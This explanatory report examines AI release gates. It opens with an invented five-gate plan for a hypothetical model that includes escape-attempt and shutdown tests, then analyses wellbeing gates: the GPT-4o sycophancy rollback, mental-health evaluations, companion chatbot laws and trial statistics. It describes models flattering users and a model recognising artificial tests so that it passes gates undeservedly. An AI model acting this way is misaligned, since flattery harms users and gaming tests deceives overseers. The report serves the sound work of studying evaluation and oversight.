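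### Five gates for Tern

Tern's developer plans to release Tern to twelve security firms and then to the public, and could combine these ideas in a sequence like the one in the table. The sequence is invented. Its first and third gates resemble OpenAI's progression from isolated research to internal use, but it gives outsiders more power than OpenAI does.

Containment comes first because the hacking test is dangerous without it. The second gate is a capability threshold, so failing it makes the fourth and fifth gates stricter rather than stopping Tern. Later decisions go to people with less to gain from the launch, because by then more people are exposed and a mistake is harder to reverse. The gates also use different kinds of evidence. If Tern recognises artificial tests, it might pass the second and third gates undeservedly, but the fourth relies on human attackers and the fifth on real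 work.

Only the third and fifth of the five gates directly test whether Tern stays within its instructions, so there are two direct chances to catch a model that does not. If each gate misses 20 per cent of models with that fault and the gates are independent, 4 per cent will pass both. If models had two equally easy attempts at each gate, 13 per cent would pass both. The developer therefore sets a stricter pass mark for second attempts and announces it before the first.

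| Gate | Criterion | Gatekeeper | Evidence | If Tern fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before dangerous tests | Tern cannot reach outside systems, and staff can stop it within a minute | Head of security, with a veto for a reviewer from another team | Escape attempts by engineers and by Tern's predecessor; a timed shutdown drill | No hacking tests or further training until staff fix the fault and pass a new set of escape attempts |
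| 2. Capability | Hacking score at least 15 points below the threshold | Outside evaluator | Sealed tasks, using the best tools and a version of Tern that rarely refuses | The developer treats Tern as over the threshold, and gates 4 and 5 require stronger safeguards |
| 3. Internal deployment | Tern stays within its instructions | Safety committee that can refuse the product team | Replayed coding work, with graders checked against planted faults | Tern stays in isolation; one more attempt after changes, with new tasks |
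| 4. Release to twelve firms | Safeguards withstand skilled misuse | Board committee | Time an outside red team needs to get past the safeguards; tests of access controls | No partner access; one more attempt, with a different red team |
| 5. General release | Residual risk stays below a stated level with millions of users | Regulator with power to refuse | Monitored use by staff and partners, compared with the developer's forecasts; a safety case with a written dissent | Access stays limited to the twelve firms, or ends if their use revealed the danger; after a second failure, the developer abandons public release of this version |

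## How have companies and lawmakers made users' wellbeing a release criterion?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

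### Why the update passed

Automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour had generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

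OpenAI's own experts also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Some of them reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because its numbers were good, despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

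The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy, because a model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its measurements of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The company also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or experts' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. This gives testers' concerns more influence than before, but OpenAI did not say how strong those concerns must be to block a launch, and it still makes the decision itself.

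### Dangerous answers and worse lives

A gate against acute harm tests whether a model gives dangerous answers to users in crisis, such as someone planning suicide. A broader gate would test whether people's lives go better because they use the model. A model could pass the first gate but fail the second. For example, someone who talks to a flattering chatbot every evening for six months might drop their friends and quit a good job without ever getting an answer that a reviewer would call dangerous.

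Most of what companies and lawmakers have done since April 2025 concerns acute harm. In August that year, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. It also admitted that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and said it was working on its safeguards for long conversations.

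### How OpenAI scores its models

In October 2025 OpenAI added two subjects to the standard tests it runs before each release, which already covered suicide and self-harm (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). One is emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that interferes with the user's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. The other is mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania.

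These situations make up a small share of use. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 per cent, including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so if the rates had stayed the same, each figure would represent at least 1.5 million people.

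In the original tests, the model writes the next reply in a difficult conversation, and another AI model judges whether the reply complies with OpenAI's policies. The score is the share of replies that comply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results. The October version of GPT-5 scored 92.6 per cent on mental health and 97.6 per cent on emotional reliance, while the August version scored 27.3 and 50.7 per cent on the same new tests. OpenAI had picked cases that its existing models handled badly. Still, the August model had passed every gate in force at its release and had been in use for seven weeks.

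Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A consistent grader can still detect a change between models, but this much disagreement makes it hard to say what score is good enough.

OpenAI has since added tests in which an AI model plays a distressed user and responds to what the tested model says. These can reveal problems that appear only after many turns. The score is the share of the tested model's messages that comply with policy, so a conversation with 19 compliant replies and one serious violation scores 95 per cent.

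### Has a bad score ever stopped a release?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for these tests or delayed a model because of them. The table lists results from its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6* (2026) and September 2026 card for the GPT-6 models. OpenAI released every model in the table.

| Model | Result compared with its predecessor |
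|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, not statistically significant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, August 2026 | Self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, statistically significant |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Better on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm |
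| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | No statistically significant differences |

The August release is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 promise. On the self-harm test, the share of messages that broke policy had risen from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI went ahead because online experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy after launch. It gave the reassuring online result more weight than the worrying test, much as it had with GPT-4o.

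The online result was probably weak evidence. In November 2025, OpenAI had warned that such measurements have wide margins of error, because bad responses are very rare and the experiments are fairly small. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05 per cent of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, so an experiment covering 200,000 messages with each model would include about 100 such messages per model. If the old model mishandled 1 per cent of those and the new one 3 per cent, staff would see about one bad answer from the old model and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

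There is a case for OpenAI's decision to release the model, since the simulated users are deliberately difficult and the new model did better than the version of GPT-5.5 Instant launched in May, which scored 83.9 per cent on the same test. But a rule against statistically significant declines would have blocked the release, and OpenAI had no published rule to apply instead.

OpenAI does publish numbers of this kind for biology. Its GPT-6 card lists a score of 54 per cent on questions about laboratory procedures as an indicator of High capability, and GPT-6 Sol scored 44.4 per cent. Readers can see how close the model came to that level, but they can compare the wellbeing results only with those of earlier models.

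A fixed pass mark would also need a fixed test. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4 per cent on self-harm in the May card and 81.6 per cent in the August one. OpenAI says that its tests, graders and older models change over time, and warns readers not to compare scores across cards. A 90 per cent pass mark would therefore have meant something different in May and August. OpenAI could solve this by keeping one sealed set of conversations unchanged for a year, alongside newer tests.

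In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi makes the more basic objection that these tests measure only whether the model broke the company's policy, when what matters most is whether the reply helped or harmed the user. A model could comply by giving every distressed person a hotline number and ending the conversation. Some would need exactly that, but others might feel dismissed and stop asking for help.

### Teenagers and outside tests

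OpenAI began publishing separate results for users under 18 in August 2026. The results cover six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them. A month after Astra's release, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product failed in five key areas of the group's testing. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI showed that its model had improved on the previous one, while Common Sense Media judged whether the product was good enough for teenagers.

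Transluce, an independent research lab, published a much larger comparison in August. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but sometimes responded poorly when suicide came up in role play or creative writing. Apps can have extra safeguards or instructions, so Transluce also studied how the apps most people use differ from the versions most evaluators test. The models were released between May 2024 and July 2026, so the results came after the decisions to release them.

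### Anthropic, Google and Character.AI

Anthropic runs similar tests. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had responded appropriately in 86 per cent of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56 per cent for Opus 4.1. Anthropic did not give a score below which it would withhold a model, and none of the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy concerns users' mental health.

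Google stated in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had met "required launch thresholds" for child safety set by Google's expert teams. These thresholds are a true release gate, but Google did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. The card also gave no separate result for emotional reliance.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made its largest change in November 2025, about three years after the service opened to the public. Following lawsuits from families, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was stricter than any measure OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had adopted for teenagers, and it didn't depend on a model's test score.

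### Companion chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. A company may not operate one unless it has a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. The companion must also remind users that it isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

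California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids companies to let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have published a suicide-prevention protocol and follow it. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

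Both laws formally apply before release, because a company cannot lawfully open its service without a protocol, but in practice they operate mostly after release. No official has to approve the protocol or check that it works, and a company could release a much worse model under the same protocol without telling anyone. California's annual figures will also be hard to interpret, since a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing them.

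Another California bill, AB 1064, came closer to a real gate. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging a child to self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, because he feared it could amount to a total ban for minors. That was a fair concern, since almost any chatbot can give a bad answer if someone tries for long enough. A limit on how often such answers occur would have been easier to meet and to test.

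Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both require suicide protocols and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. They also restrict techniques that play on minors' emotions to keep them talking. These restrictions cover more than acute harm, because they target the product's design and can apply even if no single message is dangerous. But neither law requires a company to show regulators anything before launch.

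In August 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy, and a company cannot get permission by passing a test or presenting evidence. Licensed professionals can still use AI for administrative and some supporting work.

### Chatbots that claim to treat mental illness

Whether a chatbot needs the FDA's authorisation before it can be sold depends largely on what its maker claims. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease is a medical device, so a maker that advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression generally needs authorisation. If the maker promises only to help people relax or manage everyday stress, the chatbot may count as a "general wellness" product, which the FDA mostly leaves alone when the risk is low.

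The FDA has cleared some mental health software, including Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression that gives patients set lessons and exercises. It had not authorised any mental health devices based on generative AI when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025. The advisers considered what evidence a company should provide for a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression, and how to monitor its use by patients.

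Because the need for FDA authorisation depends on what a company claims about its product, a small company that wants to prove its chatbot helps faces a stricter gate than a large one that makes no such claim. Woebot, a therapy chatbot with years of research behind it, shut down in June 2025, and its founder attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. ChatGPT needs no authorisation because OpenAI does not sell it as a treatment, although the company acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that people had begun using it for deeply personal advice.

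The FDA doesn't classify chatbots only by what people talk about with them, because that would make nearly every general chatbot a medical device, and might do the same to search engines. A regulator could avoid that by covering only chatbots with a very large audience, or only the features a company builds for people in distress.

### Where these gates fall

OpenAI's emotional reliance test falls between the two kinds of gate. It covers a harm that builds up over months, but it measures what the model writes, not what happens to the user. A model could recommend seeing friends in every conversation and still keep someone at home talking to it. The company has also widened its tests beyond emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships, and it also grades the model's replies. By October, the benchmark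 had its own section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

| Practice or law | Before or after release? | Acute harm or better lives? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests | Before, with no published pass mark | Mostly acute harm; OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance |
| Google's child safety tests | Before, with unpublished pass marks | Acute harm |
| Character.AI's age limit | After | Both, by keeping minors out of open-ended chat |
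| New York and California | A protocol before launch, but enforcement afterwards | Mostly acute harm |
| Washington and Oregon, from January 2027 | A protocol before launch, but enforcement afterwards | Acute harm, and some causes of dependence in minors |
| FDA authorisation | Before sale, if the product is intended to treat an illness | Whether patients' symptoms improve |

Only the FDA's gate requires evidence about what happens to users, and that evidence usually covers one illness over a few weeks or months. A trial that measured only depression would not show whether a patient whose score improved could also have become more dependent on the chatbot.

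## Can wellbeing be measured well enough to hold back a release?

Researchers can measure some effects of AI on people precisely enough to justify holding back a model that does common and fairly large harm, but they cannot yet show, in the time between two releases, whether a model makes people's lives better or worse overall. This is partly because a trial needs so many people, and partly because "wellbeing" covers several things that can move in opposite directions.

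### Four things wellbeing can mean

*Life satisfaction* is a person's own judgement of their life as a whole, often given as a rating out of ten. *Momentary feeling* is how good or bad they feel at a particular time. *Psychological functioning* includes having a sense of purpose, feeling capable, making one's own decisions and feeling close to other people. *Objective conditions* are facts that somebody else could check, such as health, income and time spent with friends.

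Suppose a widower starts talking to an AI companion every evening. His mood rises from 4 to 7 out of 10 while they talk. After three months he rates his life as a whole at 6, the same as before. He now sees his friends once a week instead of three times, and doubts that he could cope without the companion. A gate based on mood would pass this companion, a measure of life satisfaction would show no change, and a gate based on functioning or social contact might stop it. Better surveys would not resolve this disagreement, because all four measurements may be correct. It is also unclear whether seeing his friends less has harmed him, since he may not have enjoyed those evenings much.

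*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews studies which found that AI companions can ease loneliness in the moment, but that heavy and dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse. The effects vary with age, patterns of use and attachment style, meaning how a person tends to form and rely on close bonds.

### Benchmarks that grade the replies

The quickest way to test a model's effect on wellbeing is to grade what it writes. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer, including ones from professional licensing exams. Others ask for advice about a realistic situation, and judge models acting as experts in each dimension grade the replies.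 The judges can also grade an answer about money on character or meaning.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, which is the seventh root of their product. This penalises uneven results, but a model can still get a fairly high score with one very weak dimension. Six scores of 80 and one of 20 give a geometric mean of 66, compared with an ordinary average of 71, so the model would still clear a pass mark of 65. A gatekeeper who wanted to protect each part of a person's life would need a separate minimum for each dimension. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100, and none performed acceptably on all seven dimensions.

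*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) grades whole conversations. Its 809 criteria are drawn from 26 earlier or newly submitted benchmarks. Of the criteria, 460 describe behaviour a model should show, such as encouraging human relationships, and 349 describe behaviour it should avoid, such as coaxing the user to keep chatting. For each criterion, an AI model plays the user in three scenarios, once as a teenager and once as an adult, and tries for up to six turns to make the tested model fail. A judge model then decides whether the behaviour occurred.

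Ten models took part in 48,540 of these conversations. They did the desirable thing 69 per cent of the time and avoided the harmful thing 53 per cent of the time. The models differed much more in how often they avoided harm, from 30 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. They avoided psychological harms 45 per cent of the time on average.

These figures would be hard to turn into a pass mark. When several outside experts rated the same conversations, the judge model's ratings matched the majority's 83 per cent of the time, but pairs of experts agreed only 44 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion. All ten models failed every conversation on a group of seven criteria about intruding on users' planning, so a gate that relied on those criteria would have stopped every model. Archiwaranguprok's team wants to audit the criteria before attributing the failures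 to the models.

Tests with similar names can also give very different results. OpenAI's models have usually scored above 95 per cent on the company's own test of emotional reliance. On ImpactBench's criteria for avoiding emotional dependence, the ten models averaged 35 per cent. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 60 per cent, so the two OpenAI models scored no higher than that. The two tests used different models, settings and scenarios, and ImpactBench is meant to be a stress test. Still, a gatekeeper could pass or stop a similar model by choosing one test over the other.

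Neither benchmark tracks what happens to the people who use the models. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that theirs measures "behavioral proxies for human impact", and that passing a test of support for users' agency does not show that a model makes anyone more autonomous. To validate such a benchmark, researchers would have to give people different models for some weeks and check whether those with the better-scoring models fared better. Nobody appears to have done this for either benchmark.

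### Trials that measure people

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial in this area. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

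On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, and the time of year may have contributed. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. But they chose how long to chat, and someone whose month was going badly for other reasons may have chatted more.

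The trial also gives a reason to doubt benchmarks that grade replies. The text version wrote empathetic messages 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the neutral voice, and it reminded people more often of the value of human connection. It would probably have scored higher on such a benchmark. Yet for the same amount of use, people who typed ended the month slightly lonelier and slightly more dependent than people who used either voice, though the advantage of voice faded with heavy use.

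Later trials have compared more specific alternatives. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an open model so that it sought or avoided a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a neutral one (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks, while a control group gave them up for a day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Cachia, Zhao and colleagues gave students an app designed to improve their wellbeing (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026).

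The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores usually vary.

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, four weeks | Relationship-seeking AI against relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional health 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05); social health +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 American adults in four groups, three weeks | Flattering AI against neutral AI | Satisfaction with real social contact −0.20; no significant change in time spent with others |
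| Zhao and colleagues | 625 American ChatGPT users, two weeks | Two weeks without AI against one day | Loneliness −0.10; frequency of in-person contact +0.18; no significant effect on broader wellbeing |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 American students, six weeks | Wellbeing app against a waiting list | Positive mood +0.33 by week six; no significant effect on depression or anxiety |

The first trial's results were mixed, like the widower's. Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than relationship-avoiding AI did, but this benefit shrank over the month and emotional and social health did not improve. Attachment grew, however, and for every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking version, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

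In the flattery trial, people spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed it less, so a gate based only on hours with friends would have missed the effect. Most wellbeing tests would also miss a harm suggested by the trial in which people gave up AI. Its participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and without it some asked relatives and colleagues for recipes or ideas. If that explains why they became less lonely, a model can contribute to loneliness just by answering practical questions well, and reviewers would find nothing wrong with its replies.

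The wellbeing app produced the largest benefit, but students knew whether they were using it or were in the control group waiting for it. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third holds shares in it. Studies with no control group are weaker still. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports improvement among users of a mental health chatbot, but acknowledges that they might have recovered anyway. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever they do.

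### How many people, and for how long?

Before a trial can rule out harm, somebody has to choose a *margin*, the largest average loss the gatekeeper will accept. If the new model is in fact no worse than its comparison, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the margin in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits to 2.5 per cent the chance of clearing a model whose harm is exactly as large as the margin. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of clearing a harmless one.

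| Largest acceptable harm | People in each group | If 20% drop out | If starting scores predict final scores well (correlation 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 490 | 140 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,960 | 570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 7,850 | 2,260 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. The numbers in the last column are lower because measuring each person's loneliness at the start lets researchers remove much of the natural variation between people. This partly explains how Kirk's team could rule out an average loss of more than about 0.05 SD in emotional health with some 2,000 people in total.

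Smaller trials can easily make a harmful system look safe. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. It found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, and without adjusting for starting scores, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be almost 0.3 standard deviations. The trial could therefore have missed a harm that a gatekeeper would want to stop.

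A company with a billion users can find 12,560 volunteers, so time is the harder constraint. Less than eleven weeks separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. A trial with two weeks of recruitment, four weeks of use and two weeks of analysis would take eight of them. It would also need a nearly finished model at the start, and any later change to the model's personality would weaken the result. Fang's team published their findings on GPT-4o in March 2025. A month later, OpenAI released and soon withdrew a flattering update to the model, which the trial had not tested.

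Four weeks may also be too short. In the trial in which people gave up AI, differences in their sense of competence and autonomy were not significant after two weeks but appeared in a follow-up two weeks later. Dependence, loss of friendships and neglect of skills could take years to develop. A year-long trial would last almost five times as long as the interval between the two Astra models, so few people would still be using the model when the result arrived.

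### Who leaves the trial, and who is harmed?

Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached only 439 of them, or 37 per cent, about a year later. Those who had kept up heavy, personal use spent less time with other people and reported lower wellbeing. Because the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, this could mean that companions displace friends or that people with fewer friends use companions more often. The users who could not be reached may also have fared better or worse than the rest.

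Dropout can bias even a randomised trial. In Zhao's trial, 14 per cent of the people who gave up AI for two weeks had left by the end, compared with 26 per cent of the control group. Suppose the people who left the control group were 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed, while those who left the AI-free group were typical of that group. This would create a false difference of about 0.10 SD, as large as the trial's effect on loneliness. Zhao and colleagues allowed for dropout in their analysis and got similar results with a second method, which makes it less likely that dropout explains the effect, though neither method can fully correct for unrecorded differences.

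An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. If a model makes a tenth of its users worse off by 0.5 SD and everyone else better off by 0.06, the average effect is roughly zero and the model passes. The OpenAI–MIT study suggests that some users may be at greater risk. People with a stronger tendency towards attachment ended up lonelier, and those who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent, though Fang's team describe these findings as exploratory. To rule out a harm of 0.1 SD in a group that makes up 5 per cent of users, a trial would need 31,400 people in each arm unless it specifically recruited that group. The most vulnerable people are usually the least studied, because a trial cannot ethically assign someone in a suicidal crisis to a chatbot that might make things worse.

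### When the measure becomes the target

A wellbeing measure may stop working once a release depends on it. If a benchmark rewards encouraging human relationships, a developer can train its model to end each reply by asking whether the user has called a friend lately. The score would rise whether or not users called their friends. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) warn more generally in *Optimising for Flourishing* that a powerful AI system that pursues a proxy such as engagement can damage what the proxy was supposed to represent.

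Users' preferences are an unreliable substitute for measures of wellbeing because using a model changes them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had people describe an emotional experience for five minutes to either a human or an AI, and some did not get the one they wanted. Only those who had asked for the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In the data from the 28-day OpenAI study, personal conversations also shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI.

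Preferences after a short trial are especially misleading. When 500 people tried three styles of AI, 55 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one, the style that lowered satisfaction with real social contact in the longer trial. In Kirk's trial, the relationship-seeking AI began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found it, but the lead had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth session. A company that chooses between versions based on first impressions will tend to release the one whose appeal fades.

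A gatekeeper can make the test harder to game by keeping the test conversations secret and checking the scores against trials. Outcomes such as loneliness are harder to fake than replies, though flattery from a model might lead people to give happier survey answers. Asking about several outcomes and recording some behaviour would help to catch that.

### Whose idea of a good life, and whose margin?

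The Flourishing AI Benchmark includes faith as one of its seven dimensions. Most of its framework comes from the work of the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele, who treated religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Gloo, the technology company that directed the research, added the faith dimension, drawing on studies by the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture. For many religious people, a measure without faith would leave out what matters most. But a model's low score on faith lowers its total even for a secular user, to whom that score may be irrelevant.

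Cultures also differ on dimensions of wellbeing that seem less contested. If a chatbot encourages a 25-year-old to defy her parents, one family may think it supports her autonomy, while another thinks it damages her closest relationships. The four trials in the table took place in Britain and the United States, so they provide little evidence about how the same models affect people in India or Nigeria.

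Even if everyone accepts the measure, somebody has to choose the margin of acceptable loss. A small loss per person can leave many more people needing help. A loss of 0.1 SD would move an average person only from the 50th to the 46th percentile. But suppose scores follow a bell curve and 5 per cent of users already score low enough to need help. If everyone's score fell by 0.1 SD, that share would rise to about 6.1 per cent, which is 11 million more people among a billion users.

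The burden of proof matters as much as the margin. In the flattery trial, satisfaction with social contact fell by 0.20 SD, with a rough 95 per cent interval for the fall of 0.05 to 0.35 SD, given four groups of equal size. If the developer had to rule out a loss greater than 0.1 SD, it could not do so, and the flattering model would fail. But critics could not prove a loss greater than 0.1 SD either, so the company could release the model if the burden were on them.

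Even a strict margin can let wellbeing decline over time if each model is compared only with the last. With a margin of 0.05 SD, five releases could add up to a loss of 0.25 SD without any of them failing. A gatekeeper could prevent this by comparing users of every new model with users of the same older one, or with a group that does not use AI.

Ruan and colleagues argue that the public should have a say in how societies define flourishing and weigh its parts, and that a gain in one part must not conceal an unacceptable loss in another. They offer this as a framework that still needs testing. A company is poorly placed to set the margin alone, because it earns money from the release while its users bear the loss. A regulator could set it after public consultation and before the trial, much as a drug company must name its endpoint in advance.

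A regulator should also be wary of overruling adults who understand the trade-off. Zhao's participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and many people would probably want more money than that. Some may reasonably accept slightly more loneliness in return for help with their work. The case for intervening is stronger when users are children, the harm is hard to notice or people find it difficult to stop.

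### Two kinds of gate that could work now

One way to address these difficulties is to measure wellbeing during a staged release. A company could give a new model to a randomly chosen group of consenting users, leave a similar group on the old one, and survey both for four weeks before widening access. Companies already compare versions this way to see which one users prefer. If one invited user in twenty took part and stayed to the end, about 250,000 invitations would be enough to test a margin of 0.05 SD. Such a low response would make the sample unrepresentative, so the company would also need to deliberately recruit some users who are lonely, young or use the model heavily.

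The company could keep small groups of users on the old and new models for a year to look for slower effects. The results would come too late to stop the release, but they could lead the company to change the model's personality, restrict a feature or tighten the next gate.

The other response is to limit the gate to clear harms in what the model writes. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that a chatbot should not encourage suicide, urge a teenager to keep secrets from her parents or tell a lonely man that it understands him better than his family does. Testers can count such replies before release and set a maximum rate. This gate would miss the widower's lost evenings and the loneliness that may come from good practical answers, but it would stop some bad models.

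A limit on clearly harmful replies is practical before any release. Trials are better for major changes in how a model relates to people, such as a warmer personality, a permanent memory or a companion mode, because three or four weeks was long enough to detect an effect of flattery. During a trial, a company could keep the old personality while releasing the new model's other abilities. The evidence does not yet support a gate that requires every model to improve people's lives overall, and a regulator that imposed one would be choosing between models largely on noise in the measurements.

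### The welfare of the models themselves

A wellbeing criterion could also cover the AI system itself, if it has experiences that can go well or badly for it. Nobody knows whether any current model does, but Anthropic has published welfare assessments of several of its models, beginning with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

For that first assessment, researchers offered the model pairs of tasks, sometimes with the option of doing neither, and found that it consistently avoided harmful ones. The researchers also let two copies of the model talk freely, and the conversations often turned to consciousness and spiritual themes. They searched records of early use for apparent distress or happiness, and tested when the model would end a conversation if it could. An outside group, Eleos AI Research, interviewed the model about its situation.

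The choices between tasks are the strongest of these results because other researchers can repeat the test and check whether the pattern holds. But a system can have consistent preferences without feeling anything. A chess program consistently prefers some moves to others, and few people think it suffers when it loses.

A model's reports about itself are weaker evidence. The model has learned from human writing about feelings, so it can describe distress convincingly whether or not it has any. Its developer may also have trained it to talk about itself in a particular way, and a leading question can change its answer. A doctor can check a person's report of pain by looking for an injury, watching how the person moves and drawing on experience of other human bodies, but there is no comparable check for a model. If Tern reports that it is content, that may be true, or Tern may be imitating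 its training data or repeating an answer that earned a reward.

Users' impressions are no more reliable. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with relationship-seeking AI, compared with a relationship-avoiding version, raised people's sense that AI seems conscious by 11 points out of 100 and their belief that it is conscious by about 5 points. The researchers had adjusted the model to simulate emotion, claim experiences of its own and show more interest in the user, so these impressions followed from that adjustment. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity may eventually show whether its reports depend on the states they describe, but somebody would still have to explain why a given state amounts to suffering.

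Anthropic does not appear to have named any result that would stop a release, so its welfare assessments are not a release gate. A pass mark would need an agreed measure, a level that counts as bad and a remedy that helps the model, and all three are missing. Retraining a model that expresses distress might remove only the expression. Holding back its release would limit how many copies run, but any suffering during training would already have happened.

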